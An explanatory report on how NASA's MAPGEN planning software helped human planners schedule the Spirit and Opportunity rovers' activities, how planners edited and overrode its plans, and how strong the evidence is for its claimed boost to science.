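The search can depart from the initial schedule. If putting A first causes a conflict, it can still try B first. This freedom is necessary because the initial schedule may be impossible. That schedule leaves out the rules against overlap, so it can put a drive and an arm movement at the same time, or three panoramas in the same hour. It can guide the search towards an order that the scientists' constraints require, but it can't show whether everything will fit. It also doesn't help with a request that arrives after MAPGEN has made the schedule.

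### Waking the computer and warming the instruments

Most activities needed the computer to be on, but the scientists didn't request those periods. According to the NASA release that SpaceNews carried, MAPGEN "even decides when the rovers wake up", though much of that decision follows from the rest of the plan.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that activities need the computer from 9:30 to 10:15, from 10:25 to 11:00 and from 13:00 to 13:40, and that shutting it down and restarting it takes 20 minutes. The 10-minute gap between the first two activities is too short for that, so the computer has to stay on from 9:30 to 11:00. It can then sleep until shortly before 13:00. If the TAP moves the last activity to 11:00, the computer stays on until 11:40 and the rover avoids a restart.

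Heaters create similar dependencies. A mechanism needs more warming early in the morning than at midday, so moving an activity can change how long its heater runs as well as when. Two activities scheduled close together may also be able to share one warm-up. Having the software schedule the computer and the heaters spared the TAP a lot of routine work, but it also meant that rescheduling a single picture could change the rover's energy use by much more than the camera itself consumed.

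### Why energy was different

EUROPA could check a plan's timing without choosing a time for each activity. Checking battery use required specific times, because a flexible plan allows many timetables and some of them may use too much energy at the wrong moment.

Suppose the battery holds 200 watt-hours at 10:00 and must never fall below 100. After covering the rover's basic needs, the solar panels add 50 watt-hours to the battery each hour. Two observations use 80 watt-hours each and can happen at any time from 10:00 to noon. For simplicity, suppose also that each observation uses its energy instantly. If both happen at 10:00, the battery falls to 40, which is below the limit. If one happens at 10:00 and the other at noon, the charge falls to 120, recovers to 220 and then falls to 140, which is safe.

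Whichever observation comes second has to wait until 11:12, when the panels have added 60 watt-hours. So either one observation or the other must happen at 11:12 or later, and a simple temporal network can't express this "or". In principle, the search could pick one of the two options, as it does for activities that may not overlap. But the 11:12 limit depends on everything else that uses power. If another activity uses 20 watt-hours at 10:00, the limit moves to 11:36. Each change to the plan could therefore change the rule that the search has to satisfy.

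APGEN could calculate the battery charge only for a schedule in which every activity had a fixed time, and it couldn't work out how to repair the schedule. The result was also a forecast because, as Smith points out, the initial charge, the sunlight and the energy each activity would use were all uncertain.

The developers did try to automate the repairs. Before the landing, Ai-Chang and colleagues described a form of local search, in which the software evaluates possible changes to a plan and makes those that improve it. The changes had to be more elaborate than in ordinary schedule repair, partly because adding an activity can free up a resource, as the morning nap that Opportunity's team added in 2013 did. An extra radio session could also free space in the rover's memory.

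Automatic repair had only limited success. One likely difficulty is that the software must simulate the sol again to evaluate a change, which may also affect the heaters and the computer. Another is that some repairs only work in combination. Suppose two observations keep the computer on in the afternoon. Moving one to the morning saves little because the computer has to stay on for the other, but moving both lets it sleep all afternoon. A search that accepts only changes that help by themselves may never move either observation.

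Other considerations also fell outside the timing test. The battery could never fall below a minimum level, and the mission preferred to end a plan with it above a certain higher level. Ai-Chang and colleagues planned to have the software minimise the rotation of the camera mast, because they expected the mechanism to have a limited life.

### Enforced or flagged?

Descriptions of MAPGEN differ on what happened when a plan broke a rule. In the NASA release, Ari Jónsson, a MAPGEN developer, describes "uniform enforcement of the flight and mission rules". Smith writes that MAPGEN enforced constraints when the TAP placed activities, but flagged violations when the TAP removed or reordered them.

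Treating timing separately from resources resolves most of the disagreement. MAPGEN enforced the scientists' time windows, the required gaps between observations and the flight rules against overlap. Bresina and colleagues report that users sometimes wanted to work temporarily with a plan that broke a rule, and that the developers designed a way to switch rules off but never had the chance to build it. Their account fits a system that enforced these rules much better than one that only warned users about violations.

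Battery limits, by contrast, produced warnings after APGEN had simulated the plan. Reordering activities could easily cause a warning because it changed when they drew on the battery. Removing a radio session could also cause one if the session would have emptied the memory. Smith's description fits these cases but is too broad for timing, while Jónsson's is too broad for energy.

When requests competed for time, MAPGEN could reject one based on its priority and allowance. When a plan met every time constraint but ran the battery too low, the search had no similar way to choose what to drop, so the TAP usually had to find something to move, shorten or take out.

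## How did human planners build, change and override its plans?

A TAP could have MAPGEN plan a whole sol with one command, or move a single picture ten minutes later by dragging it on the screen. Most of the evidence about which commands the TAPs preferred comes from the developers, who took part in the first months of operations and later wrote about what had and hadn't worked. Barrett and colleagues, who were not on the MAPGEN team, describe how people edited plans in 2009. Two TAPs also wrote blog posts about their shifts, in 2011 and 2013.

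### Getting requests into the plan

MAPGEN has three commands for moving requests from the hopper into the plan. They differ in how much the TAP leaves to the search.

With "Plan all," MAPGEN chooses which observations to include and sets their order and times, using the priorities and constraints that came with the requests. Observations it leaves out stay in the hopper.

With "plan selected goals", the TAP picks some of the requests and has MAPGEN fit them into the existing plan. MAPGEN finds times for them, adds supporting activities such as heating, and sequences any that must not overlap. It may also move activities already in the plan, but it keeps them as close to their previous times as it can.

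"Place selected goals" works on one activity at a time, despite its name. The TAP chooses the activity and roughly when it should happen, and MAPGEN searches for a valid plan that places the activity as close to that time as possible.

In an invented example, the scientists want a 60-minute panorama and a 45-minute infrared reading. Both have to happen between 10:00 and 12:30, and both need the mast, so they can't overlap. The TAP plans the panorama first, and MAPGEN puts it at 10:00. The TAP then asks for the infrared reading at 10:55. The panorama runs until 11:00 and cannot start any earlier. If the reading went first, it would have to start by 10:45 to leave room for the panorama. MAPGEN therefore puts the reading at 11:00, which is five minutes from the time the TAP wanted, while 10:45 is ten minutes from it.

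The TAP can also "unplan" an activity, which sends it back to the hopper. For example, to see whether a longer drive would fit, the TAP can unplan the infrared reading, plan the drive, and then have MAPGEN try to put the reading back in. If the reading no longer fits, the TAP can ask the scientists whether they would rather have the reading or the longer drive.

### Moving an activity by hand

TAPs could edit activities through forms and menus, but they usually changed an activity's time by dragging it along the timeline. In what the developers call a constrained move, the activity stopped at either end of its allowed range. When the TAP let go, the software moved other activities if necessary. Ai-Chang and colleagues call the effect "tactile feedback", because the user learned the plan's limits when the activity stopped moving.

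In the example, the TAP drags the panorama from 10:00 to 10:20. It now ends at 11:20, so MAPGEN moves the infrared reading from 11:00 to 11:20. The TAP can keep pushing the two activities later until the panorama starts at 10:45. The reading then runs from 11:45 to 12:30, which leaves no time to move them any later.

The 10:45 limit applies only if the panorama comes before the reading, an order that neither the scientists nor the flight rules require. MAPGEN set that order when it added the reading and kept it during the move. A TAP who wanted the panorama at 11:30 could not move it past 10:45 and would see no reason why.

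The developers provided the super-move for this case. It temporarily ignores the orderings that MAPGEN has added, so the TAP can drag the panorama to 11:30, and it ends at 12:30. The reading no longer fits after the panorama and has to go before it. MAPGEN therefore reverses the order of the two activities by moving the reading from its original place at 11:00 to 10:45, the smallest change that works.

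A super-move relaxes only the orderings that MAPGEN added. The panorama still can't run past 12:30, because that limit came from the scientists. If they had also asked for the panorama to come before the reading, the super-move would have stopped at 10:45 as well.

Either kind of move could still leave the rover short of energy. APGEN's simulation showed the battery level over the sol, and the TAP then had to decide what to change. By 2009, according to Barrett and colleagues, most of the TAPs' editing consisted of deleting or shortening science activities until the battery and other resources were within limits, then sliding later activities earlier to fill the gaps. They tried to change the plan as little as possible.

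Sliding activities was easy by then, partly because the team had usually constrained MAPGEN to schedule the science activities one after another, within the windows that the skeleton plan allowed. If a TAP deleted the first of three observations, the other two could move earlier without changing order.

The same constraints made larger changes harder. Suppose the TAP wants to move the middle observation to the next sol. Constraints keep it after the first observation and before the third, so the TAP must remove them before moving it, and may need to add new ones at its new position. Barrett and colleagues say such changes were possible but difficult, and that people rarely asked for them because of the time they took.

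### Why TAPs rarely planned everything at once

Although "plan all" was good at fitting in as many observations as possible, Bresina and colleagues report that TAPs rarely used it. Instead, they repeatedly used "plan selected goals" with a few requests at a time.

The developers don't report how often TAPs used each command. But their statement that people mostly didn't use the system's most ambitious feature is fairly credible, because they had spent years building an automated planning system and had good reason to want that feature used.

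They give two main reasons. The plans tended to lack an intuitive structure, which made them hard for the TAP to understand and to explain at the approval meeting. The plans were also often worse than they could have been, because they didn't reflect preferences that nobody had included in the model or the priorities.

The complaint about structure is mainly that the plans were hard to understand. A person might schedule all the arm work in the morning, the pictures around noon and the drive in the afternoon. Nothing in MAPGEN favored such an arrangement. It could put a picture between two arm measurements if the picture fitted there, and the plan would be just as valid and contain just as many observations. But the TAP would have to work out why each activity was placed where it was in a plan with hundreds of low-level steps.

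Scientists had preferences that MAPGEN didn't model, and a plan that went against them was worse even if the TAP understood it perfectly. For example, MAPGEN might schedule an infrared reading at 10:15 when the scientists preferred one near noon. But these preferences can't fully explain why TAPs rarely used "plan all", because a TAP could have run the command and then dragged the reading to noon. Supporting corrections by hand was one of MAPGEN's main strengths. Running "plan all" and correcting the result would have been quick if the TAP could easily see what needed correcting, which again depends on understanding the plan.

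Bresina and colleagues provide further evidence for this. They report that planning a few requests at a time led to a result similar to planning everything at once. If so, the finished plans can't have differed much in quality, and the main advantage of the slower, piecemeal method was that the TAP had followed the plan as it grew. They don't say how they judged the similarity, though. Two plans can contain nearly the same observations and still differ in ways that matter to the scientists, such as the light in a picture.

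Even with a good plan and a clear display, planners would still have had trouble explaining the plan to others. Suppose a scientist at the approval meeting asked why it left out the sky pictures. After "plan all", the TAP might only be able to say that the search had used up its allowance for them, which would not show that there was no room for them. A TAP who had tried to place the pictures at 10:00, at noon and after the drive could give a much better answer.

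The tool builders at NASA Ames came to a similar view of the job. Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues (2006), in *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble*, drew on user feedback and on the work of human-computer interaction specialists who had studied rover operations for ninety days. They point out that people negotiated over which goals went into a plan, and users then had to make the agreed changes quickly and explain the result to their colleagues. A program that returned a finished plan would help little with the negotiation. Several of MAPGEN's developers co-wrote the paper, so its support for this view is not fully independent.

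Another possible explanation is that mission staff distrusted automation or were used to planning by hand. MAPGEN met some resistance at first. According to a siliconindia profile of Kanna Rajan, the MAPGEN team was "rebuffed" when it tried to get the software into the critical part of the planning process. Interest grew when the scientists wanted a way to record the intent behind their requests, which led to the Constraint Editor.

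TAPs accepted automated planning but preferred to use it on a part of the problem small enough to check, a pattern that general distrust doesn't explain very well. They regularly let the same search choose times and orderings for the requests they selected. Aghevli and colleagues count nearly two thousand plans that the mission's planning tools had helped produce by 2006, and *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that MAPGEN was still in use for both rovers more than two years after landing.

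### Building the plan in small steps

A typical session might begin with the activities that have little scheduling freedom. The TAP pins the radio sessions to their fixed times, then adds the drive and the pictures that the team will need to plan the following sol. The TAP then adds the most important science requests, perhaps two or three at a time. After each addition, the TAP looks at what MAPGEN has done, adjusts the timing of a few activities by hand and checks the battery. The TAP adds the smaller requests last, wherever there is room.

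Bresina and colleagues say that working this way let users have a complete plan ready "at just about any time". A plan is complete in this sense if every activity in it has its supporting steps and the plan obeys the time constraints, even if many requests are still in the hopper. If the shift runs late, the TAP can stop adding activities and take the current plan to the approval meeting.

"Plan all" would give the TAP a complete plan sooner, but the TAP would then have to study the whole plan before defending it. A TAP who builds the plan in small steps has already looked at most of it by the time they add the last request. If the deadline arrives early, the plan lacks only a few low-priority observations, and the TAP can still explain the rest.

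Small steps also made failures easier to deal with. If the TAP added three requests and one came back to the hopper, only a few things could be blocking it. The TAP could unplan one of the others and try again, or ask the scientist for a shorter version. When "plan all" left twelve requests in the hopper, each might have been blocked by any activity in the plan or by a combination of them. Adding only a few requests at a time also left fewer decisions for the search, so it should have been less likely to run out of time.

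The TAP could also settle one part of the plan before building on it. Once the infrared reading was scheduled at a time the scientists liked, the reference schedule kept it there unless a later addition forced it to move. In the NASA release that SpaceNews carried, Rajan describes people going over a plan "numerous times to ensure the capture of the scientific intent". This would have been tiring if each pass had rearranged what the previous one had settled. Aghevli and colleagues later wrote that users find it disconcerting when activities jump around for no apparent reason, even if the software is correcting a violation.

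However, an ordering chosen for the first few requests can block a later request. The TAP then has to notice the problem and either reverse the order with a super-move or unplan the activities involved and start that part of the plan again.

Working in small steps was less of a sacrifice than it might seem, because "plan all" also adds activities one at a time and can run into the same problem. This may be why the two methods led to similar plans. The larger difference was that a TAP working in small steps chose what to add next and could look at the result before continuing.

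### What a TAP could override

How far a TAP could overrule the software depended on where a restriction came from.

| What the TAP wanted to change | How to change it | What still applied |
|---|---|---|
| Which observations were in the plan | Plan them or send them to the hopper | Approval by the scientists and engineers |
| The time of an activity | Choose an approximate time, drag the activity or pin it | All time constraints, including MAPGEN's own orderings |
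| An order that MAPGEN had chosen | Super-move | The scientists' constraints and the flight rules |
| A condition set by a scientist | Edit or delete the daily constraint | Agreement with the scientists |
| A flight rule on timing | No command in MAPGEN | The rule, unless the mission waived it |

Aghevli and colleagues mention that turning requests into a valid plan could require deleting or adjusting the scientists' constraints, "with the requisite negotiations". Suppose a constraint requires a drive to finish by 13:30, and the plan would work if the drive could finish at 13:40. Changing the time takes a few seconds. But the TAP may not know whether 13:30 was a rough guess or the last moment when an orbiter could receive the pictures taken after the drive, so someone has to ask.

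The TAP had no command for suspending a flight rule, even in a draft, but the mission could formally waive one. Barrett and colleagues say that this happened only in limited cases, for example when an analysis showed that a rule did not apply to the situation, or when the spacecraft was already in danger and breaking the rule would reduce the risk. The team could also waive a violation found in the final simulation of the command sequences, well after the TAP had finished with MAPGEN. Barrett and colleagues conclude that planning tools are much less useful if they treat every flight rule as absolute.

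It was also hard to restrict what MAPGEN changed. Users told the developers they wanted to keep part of a plan, such as everything before noon, unchanged while the software worked on the rest. They could pin individual activities to fixed times, but each pin left MAPGEN less flexibility to fit in new activities.

Preferences required a similar workaround. The software could restrict a reading to the hours between 10:00 and 15:00, but the scientists could not specify that noon was best. A TAP could narrow the window to 11:30–12:30, check whether everything still fitted, and widen it again if it didn't. Bresina and colleagues call this process too time-consuming and too primitive. One reading might take a minute, but with ten the TAP would have to decide which window to widen first, and each choice could affect the others.

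The team worked around some of MAPGEN's limits with other tools. Barrett and colleagues describe how the team loaded the finished schedule into an Excel spreadsheet and added notes by hand for commands that MAPGEN did not model. Scripts then turned the annotated schedule into the main command sequences. As the rovers aged and needed new housekeeping commands, the team could change the notes and scripts without changing the planning software. The spreadsheet for skeleton plans was also a workaround. At the start of the day, people only wanted to know when the rover would be awake and how much power it would use, and the full planning software required too much detail.

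By 2009, people were making many of the important choices before they opened MAPGEN. They set the windows in the skeleton plan and used constraints to put the science activities in sequence. Barrett and colleagues say that planners by then used MAPGEN mostly to inspect the plan, and that entering the constraints and planning the activities took about half an hour in total. MAPGEN still added the component steps and supporting activities, but with the science activities already in sequence, there must have been far fewer possible orderings left.

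This change may have reduced TAPs' earlier reluctance to use "plan all". If people have already put the observations in a sensible order, the software is very unlikely to return a plan with a strange structure, even when it plans them all at once. Barrett and colleagues don't say which command TAPs were using by then, so this remains uncertain.

### What TAPs wrote about the job

The two TAPs who posted descriptions of their shifts worked on Opportunity years after it landed. By then the TAP was also the sequence integration engineer, who helped turn the plan into commands. Both posts describe how a TAP learned the work and what tended to go wrong, but neither discusses MAPGEN's choices or how far to trust them.

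New TAPs learned by sitting beside an experienced one for a whole day of planning. *My first day roving on Mars* (2013) is a trainee's account of such a day. The trainee had read the training documents but found them insufficient, and describes "a bewildering array of scripts and tools" for building and checking the plan. They helped by looking for typing errors, spotting broken constraints and suggesting alternatives. A second person at the desk could catch mistakes that the software would miss, such as a correctly formatted command with the wrong number in it.

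In *A Week In the Life, bSols 2694-2696*, Lenda (2011) describes several consecutive shifts spent examining a rock called Tisdale 2. Planning days usually ran long because of surprises, such as a broken script or a problem assembling the sequences. On those days, Lenda writes, "Attitudes towards computers grow increasing hostile."

On the last shift that week, the targets were awkward to reach with Opportunity's damaged arm, and the arm planners said in the morning that they would not be ready for the approval meeting until 13:00. In Lenda's experience, a meeting that late meant a long day. But the meeting took 15 minutes and the next review 20, and the team finished earlier than it had the day before. Lenda attributes this to the extra time, which let everyone prepare and come to each meeting with the same understanding of the plan. This was only one day, but it suggests that TAPs cared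 so much about being able to explain a plan because people could approve even a complicated one quickly if they already understood it.

Lenda also gives an example of people deliberately exceeding a soft limit. Each sol, the long-term planner recommended how much data the rover should collect so that its memory would not fill up. That week the team tended to collect more than twice the recommended amount. They knew the extra data would take up memory for several sols, but they had a valuable rock within reach and decided the data was worth the trouble later. A program that treated the recommendation as a hard limit would have stopped them, but they would have had no reason to think about the consequences if the program had ignored it altogether.

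Sometimes planners changed the request itself. In a footnote to *100 Sols on Cape York* (2011), Lenda mentions a set of microscope pictures the team wanted to take in a two-by-two grid, with five pictures at each position. Engineering activities left too little time for it that day, so the team planned two smaller sets instead, each covering two positions. Moving the original request around would not have helped, and rejecting it would have lost all the pictures. To split it, someone had to know that half a grid was still useful to the scientists.

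Much of this knowledge was not in the software. Lenda filled about 100 notebook pages in 100 sols with "new tricks, bug fixes, engineering tidbits" from shifts at Endeavour Crater. Even a TAP with more than a year on the mission was finding things worth writing down, and the next TAP would have to learn many of them by watching.

The team also backed up the software's checks with its own. On the trainee's first day, they ran the plan through several rounds of checks and then confirmed all the sequences by hand. At the final review, people called out "check!" as they each confirmed that their own part was correct. Barrett and colleagues describe preparing commands as still "intensely manual" after five years. They acknowledge that this gave people more opportunities to make mistakes, but it also gave them more chances to catch mistakes before sending the commands to Mars.

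## Did MAPGEN bring more science, and how good is the evidence?

In April 2004, as Opportunity reached the end of its planned 90 sols, NASA issued a release with an estimate that MAPGEN had increased the mission's science by 20 to 40 percent. Mission staff made the estimate, and Rajan's team at Ames passed it on. The release, which SpaceNews and SpaceDaily both carried, does not name the staff or explain how they reached the figure. The three people it quotes all worked at Ames.

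That November, Pereira (2004) reported in *Making the most of Mars visit*, a local newspaper profile of Rajan, that NASA credited MAPGEN with helping to raise science productivity by more than 20 percent. NASA gave Rajan its Exceptional Service Medal for this. Since 20 percent is the bottom of the earlier range, this may well be the same estimate, so it adds little evidence.

The estimate is an impression from people who knew the mission well and had just spent three months planning with the software, so their view that it helped deserves some weight. The size of the gain is much harder to believe, because the release does not explain what the 20 to 40 percent measures or what it compares MAPGEN with.

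### More of what, and than what?

Suppose a TAP working by hand fits an eight-hour spectrometer measurement and five two-minute pictures into a sol, and MAPGEN makes room for two more pictures. The number of observations rises 33 percent, from six to eight, but observing time rises less than 1 percent, from 490 minutes to 494. If the scientists need one of the extra pictures to choose the next drive, they might value it more than everything else in the plan.

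Energy use gives a rough check on the claim. If observations used the same energy under both methods, a gain of 20 percent means that planners working by hand would have left a sixth of the usable energy unused, and a gain of 40 percent means more than a quarter. The waste may have been somewhat less, because MAPGEN could also have saved energy, for instance by letting two activities share a warm-up. But the mission used MAPGEN from the start, so there is no run of hand-planned sols for comparison.

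Mars Pathfinder, whose team planned by hand in 1997, is the obvious mission for comparison, but almost everything else about it differed too. Its one small rover, Sojourner, weighed about 10 kilograms and stayed near the lander. Spirit and Opportunity each weighed more than fifteen times as much and carried a set of instruments for studying rocks. Their team was also larger and had an extra shift.

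Sojourner covered about 100 metres in its whole mission. *Planning Mars Memory* (Linde, 2004) reports that Spirit drove 637 metres in its first 90 sols when measured by wheel turns, or 506 metres when calculated from the rover's actual positions. Spirit therefore drove at least five times as far as Sojourner, but most of the difference was clearly not due to planning software.

So a gain of 20 to 40 percent can't be a measured difference between the two missions. Someone had to estimate how much the 2004 mission would have lost if its team had planned by hand. That is hard to judge, partly because a team without MAPGEN would have adapted, perhaps by hiring more planners or asking the scientists for simpler sols.

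### Thirty minutes against four hours

Before the landing, the mission compared the two ways of planning directly. siliconindia's profile of Rajan says the developers worked on MAPGEN until August 2003, leaving little time to train its users at JPL. In the first timed rehearsal that September, the MAPGEN team failed to produce a plan within the half-hour limit. Rajan partly blamed the lack of training, saying the users had no idea how to handle the software.

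After some of the JPL staff had been trained, the mission held what the profile calls a "bake off" between manual and automated planning. MAPGEN generated a plan in 30 minutes, compared with four hours by hand.

This is better evidence than the estimate because it involves an actual comparison, and a factor of eight is large. But the profile gives no details of the requests or the people involved, and does not report whether the two plans were equally good. The failed rehearsal also shows how much the result could depend on training. The test measured speed, whereas the later claim was about science.

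Planning during the mission took longer than the bake-off would suggest. Barrett and colleagues' early figure of up to four hours per sol matches the time that planning by hand took in the bake-off, even though the TAPs now had MAPGEN. The two figures probably cover different work. A TAP on shift had to understand the plan well enough to defend it, which took longer than generating it.

The team had MAPGEN both before and after the skeleton plans cut this time, so MAPGEN alone can't explain the improvement. The software may still have been necessary, because the skeleton spreadsheet did not expand observations into their component steps or add the heating. Without MAPGEN, someone would have had to do both by hand.

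### What a faster plan was worth

Finishing a plan sooner gives people time to change it when they learn something new, or to try a second version, but does not in itself produce science.

The second shift lasted six and a quarter hours. If the handover took one hour and writing the plan took four, an hour and a quarter remained for the approval meeting and everything else. A TAP who had to start again halfway through writing the plan would not have finished. If writing the plan took half an hour, the TAP could start again after four hours and still have time for the meeting.

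Such changes could come from outside the team. Barrett and colleagues explain that the operators of the orbiters and of the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas, could shorten or cancel a rover's communication session at any time. If the TAP had counted on an afternoon pass to empty the rover's memory and that pass was lost, the TAP might have to drop observations or find another pass. MAPGEN could recalculate the timing of everything connected to the change, but the TAP decided what to give up.

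The siliconindia profile also lists "what-if analysis" among MAPGEN's functions. If the scientists were considering a longer drive, the TAP could try it in the plan and show them which observations no longer fitted. This could improve the science without adding observations, because the first workable plan is not always the one the scientists would choose. Neither the profile nor the developers' 2005 account gives a count of how often TAPs used the software this way, or how often the scientists chose the alternative.

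Relying on one program also carried a risk. Within two weeks of Spirit's landing, one of the systems running MAPGEN crashed. The developers eventually traced the problem to the computing environment or the compiler rather than MAPGEN itself. The profile mentions no lost science, but Rajan calculated that a lost sol would cost about $4.5 million, based on dividing the mission's $820 million between two rovers with 90 sols each.

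By the same arithmetic, MAPGEN's development cost of $3.25 million was less than the cost of one sol for one rover. Leaving aside training and support, MAPGEN would have paid for itself by saving one sol out of 180, a gain of about half a percent, which is too small to notice by impression alone. NASA could therefore have been right to build MAPGEN even if the estimate of 20 to 40 percent was far too high.

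### What the team learned in the meantime

The team was also getting better at running the rovers, and some of what it learned could have raised the science return as much as any planning software. Linde belonged to a group from NASA Ames that watched the scientists and engineers at work, recorded their meetings and interviewed them.

Three weeks into the mission, Linde watched scientists discuss how to shrink the data from the microscope camera. The camera takes a stack of pictures at slightly different distances so that at least one is in focus. One scientist had spent the previous 20 minutes testing stronger compression. The person who wrote the compression algorithm advised against going as low as one bit per pixel and said three bits looked the same as no loss. The group settled on three bits, and on five pictures per stack instead of seven.

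Taking five pictures per stack instead of seven lets the same amount of data cover 40 percent more stacks, before any savings from compression. The gain came from a short conversation. It applies to only one instrument, and only when data is the limit, but it equals the top of the range that NASA credited to MAPGEN in its release.

The scientists drafted their requests in the Science Activity Planner, which estimated how much of the available power a set of observations would need. Its estimates were rough and too cautious. Linde reports that the scientists also learned they could produce plans that used well over 100 percent of the power it showed as available. A team that trusted these estimates would have requested less, and MAPGEN can only schedule what people request.

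They also became better at planning several sols ahead. The science planning software handled one sol at a time and could not carry a postponed request over to the next sol, so people had to remember it. The long-term planning group developed a "Sol Tree", a chart of what the rover might do over several sols depending on how things turned out. Scientists from one theme group sometimes pointed out that another group had been waiting too long for its observations.

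The team also named the combinations of activities that it used often, so people no longer had to work them out from the beginning each time. In a "scratch and sniff", the rover ground into a rock and then examined it with its other instruments. In a "stutter stop", it halted a metre before the end of a drive, took pictures and then went on.

Linde does not mention MAPGEN. The study mostly describes the scientists' discussions, and MAPGEN came into use after those, so the omission is little evidence of how useful it was. Two of Linde's fellow fieldworkers later wrote books about the mission. William Clancey's *Working on Mars* is about how scientists explore through a robot, and Zara Mirmalek's *Making Time on Mars* is about what it was like to work by a Martian clock. The sociologist Janet Vertesi studied the team's use of images in *Seeing Like a Rover*. Observing people at work is a good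 way to learn how a tool fits into their jobs, but it can't establish how much science the same team would have produced without it.

Comparing early sols with later ones would not settle the matter either, because any improvement could have several causes. *Working the Martian night shift* (Mishkin, Limonadi and colleagues, 2006) explains that the mission kept developing its processes and tools throughout its first two years on Mars. It began with a system meant to run for less than four months and ended with one that could continue indefinitely.

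### What a fair test would have needed

A fair test would have given two equally trained TAPs the same requests, battery charge and deadline. One would have used MAPGEN and the other APGEN alone, without EUROPA. They would then have swapped tools for the next sol, so that a difference in their skill would not be mistaken for a difference between the tools.

A panel of scientists would compare two plans and choose between them without knowing which tool had produced each one. A formula could not replace the scientists because it would miss the unwritten preferences that Bresina and colleagues describe. Engineers could separately record the battery margin, the time taken and the number of mistakes found in later checks.

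The organisers could cancel a communication session or change the drive partway through some of the trials. This would test how well each method handled late changes, which may have mattered more than how well it filled a sol when nothing changed.

A third version, in which MAPGEN enforced the constraints but did not place activities itself, would also have been useful. TAPs rarely had MAPGEN plan a whole sol, so much of the benefit may have come from constrained moves and automatic warm-ups, and less from the search. A comparison of MAPGEN with APGEN alone could not show how much each contributed.

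The number of trials depends on how much the results vary. Suppose the panel scores both plans for each sol, and the percentage difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 30 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 20 percent at the usual level of significance, the test needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 20² ≈ 18 sols

At the speeds measured in the bake-off, planning each of the 18 sols both ways would have taken 81 hours, which was a lot to ask of tired people just before a landing. The mission could have run the test later, using requests from sols it had already planned.

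Such a test would have shown whether MAPGEN gave the scientists better plans for the same rover on the same sol, and roughly by how much. It would still have measured plans rather than discoveries, since a well-planned drive can fail and a picture that seemed unimportant can turn out to matter.

### After the team left Mars time

When both rovers lasted beyond their planned 90 sols, the scientists wanted to go home. Wick and colleagues describe how JPL adapted the Science Activity Planner so that the scientists could draft observations from their own institutions. Their plans reached JPL within about 30 seconds of being submitted, although a person there had to check and import any new target. According to *Remote Roving*, a Space.com article, about two-thirds of the research and operations staff left JPL.

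The people who stayed moved to weekday shifts on Earth time. They had a 10-hour deadline and often had to plan two or three sols at once. Their shifts no longer moved with the rover's data, so during some periods the team came to work while the rover was still carrying out its plan.

Barrett and colleagues say that because of this, the rovers did less each week. A rover could drive and use its arm only once per shift, because people had to see where it had ended up before planning the next move.

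| Planning schedule | Sols with a drive, at most, per week |
|---|---|
| Every sol, on Mars time | 6 or 7 |
| Every weekday | 5 |
| Monday, Wednesday and Friday | 3 |

A rover could still take pictures and other measurements on the sols in between, so the loss of science was smaller than the loss of driving. Even so, the working hours of people on Earth affected what the rovers did, and that effect is much easier to see than MAPGEN's.

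MAPGEN could not make the drive's results arrive sooner, but faster planning probably became more valuable after the change. If an orbiter session was lost during a Friday shift, the team might have to revise three sols of activities before going home. A team that needed four hours for each sol would have taken 12 hours to write the original plan, and it had only 10.

### How long the mission kept using it

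Aghevli and colleagues counted nearly two thousand plans by 2006, produced by the Science Activity Planner, the Constraint Editor and MAPGEN as parts of one process. Spirit and Opportunity had spent a total of about 1,900 sols on Mars by that autumn, so this was roughly one plan per rover per sol. The count is good evidence that the tools were reliable enough for daily use, but little evidence of how good the plans were, since a team working by hand would also have tried to produce one for every sol.

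According to Barrett and colleagues, by 2009 the scientists had switched to a newer tool, Maestro, to draft their observations, but MAPGEN was still part of the daily process. This suggests that the TAPs found it useful, though replacing it would also have been difficult. Rajan recalled that the developers needed a complete plan and a review panel's approval to change even a single character of the software during the mission.

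Opportunity kept working until 2018, and it is less clear how long MAPGEN remained in use after 2009.

Some of its automation certainly lasted until then, including the scheduling of the heaters and the computer. The team had also automated nearly all constraint entry, with a person checking for occasional errors.

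## What did planners find missing in MAPGEN?

In 2005, while both rovers were still working, MAPGEN's developers published a list of its shortcomings. The "clearest lesson" for Bresina and colleagues was that the software needed to give better explanations, especially when it could not do what the TAP had asked. An activity that did not fit went back to the hopper, and one that could not be moved past a certain time stopped there. A super-move could also fail, which left the plan unchanged, according to an earlier draft. In each case the TAP could tell that the change was impossible, but not which of the plan's many constraints prevented it.

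The developers think explanations would have made TAPs more effective on shift and helped greatly in training. They compiled the list of problems from what they saw and what users told them. The list is believable because they were reporting faults in their own work, but they don't estimate how much time or science was lost to each one.

### Why nogoods grew so long

MAPGEN had one form of explanation, the nogood, which lists the constraints behind a conflict. TAPs found nogoods useful in the Constraint Editor. During planning, however, a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints, and only the developers looked at nogoods then, to debug the software.

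Most of a nogood's length came from the component steps of activities. MAPGEN derived the duration of a panorama from its steps rather than storing it as a single number, so if the duration contributed to a conflict, the nogood had to include all the steps and the links between them. The rules against overlap often applied to steps too, such as two movements of the mast. A chain of constraints could therefore run from one activity down to its steps, across to a step of another activity and back up again.

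### Making a nogood readable

The developers proposed shortening nogoods in two steps. In an invented example, a plan contains some grinding, a picture of the surface after grinding, and an infrared reading. The TAP has pinned the reading at 13:00 and wants to add a panorama. The scientists want the panorama at 10:00 or later, then the grinding, then the picture. The picture and the reading both need the mast, and MAPGEN has scheduled the picture before the reading.

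Suppose the panorama and the picture have two component steps each and the grinding has three. Each two-step activity adds five constraints to the nogood, two for the lengths of the steps and three that tie the steps to each other and to the start and end of the activity. The three-step activity adds seven. Five more constraints link the activities to each other and to the clock, so the nogood has 22 in total.

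The first step of the compression replaces each activity's internal constraints with its total duration, which leaves eight:

| Constraint | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Panorama starts at 10:00 or later | Scientists |
| Panorama takes 60 minutes | Activity definition |
| Grinding starts after the panorama | Scientists |
| Grinding takes 120 minutes | Activity definition |
| Picture starts after the grinding | Scientists |
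| Picture takes 30 minutes | Activity definition |
| Picture ends before the infrared reading starts | MAPGEN |
| Infrared reading starts at 13:00 | TAP |

The TAP should already know all of these except the ordering that MAPGEN added. The second step therefore combines the known ones into a single statement: the picture cannot end before 13:30, but the reading starts at 13:00. The only other statement is that MAPGEN has put the picture before the reading. The TAP can now see that they should try taking the picture after the reading.

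Bresina and colleagues report that the two steps typically shortened nogoods from the mission by a factor of ten. At that rate, a nogood of 300 constraints would still leave a tired planner with about 30 statements to read.

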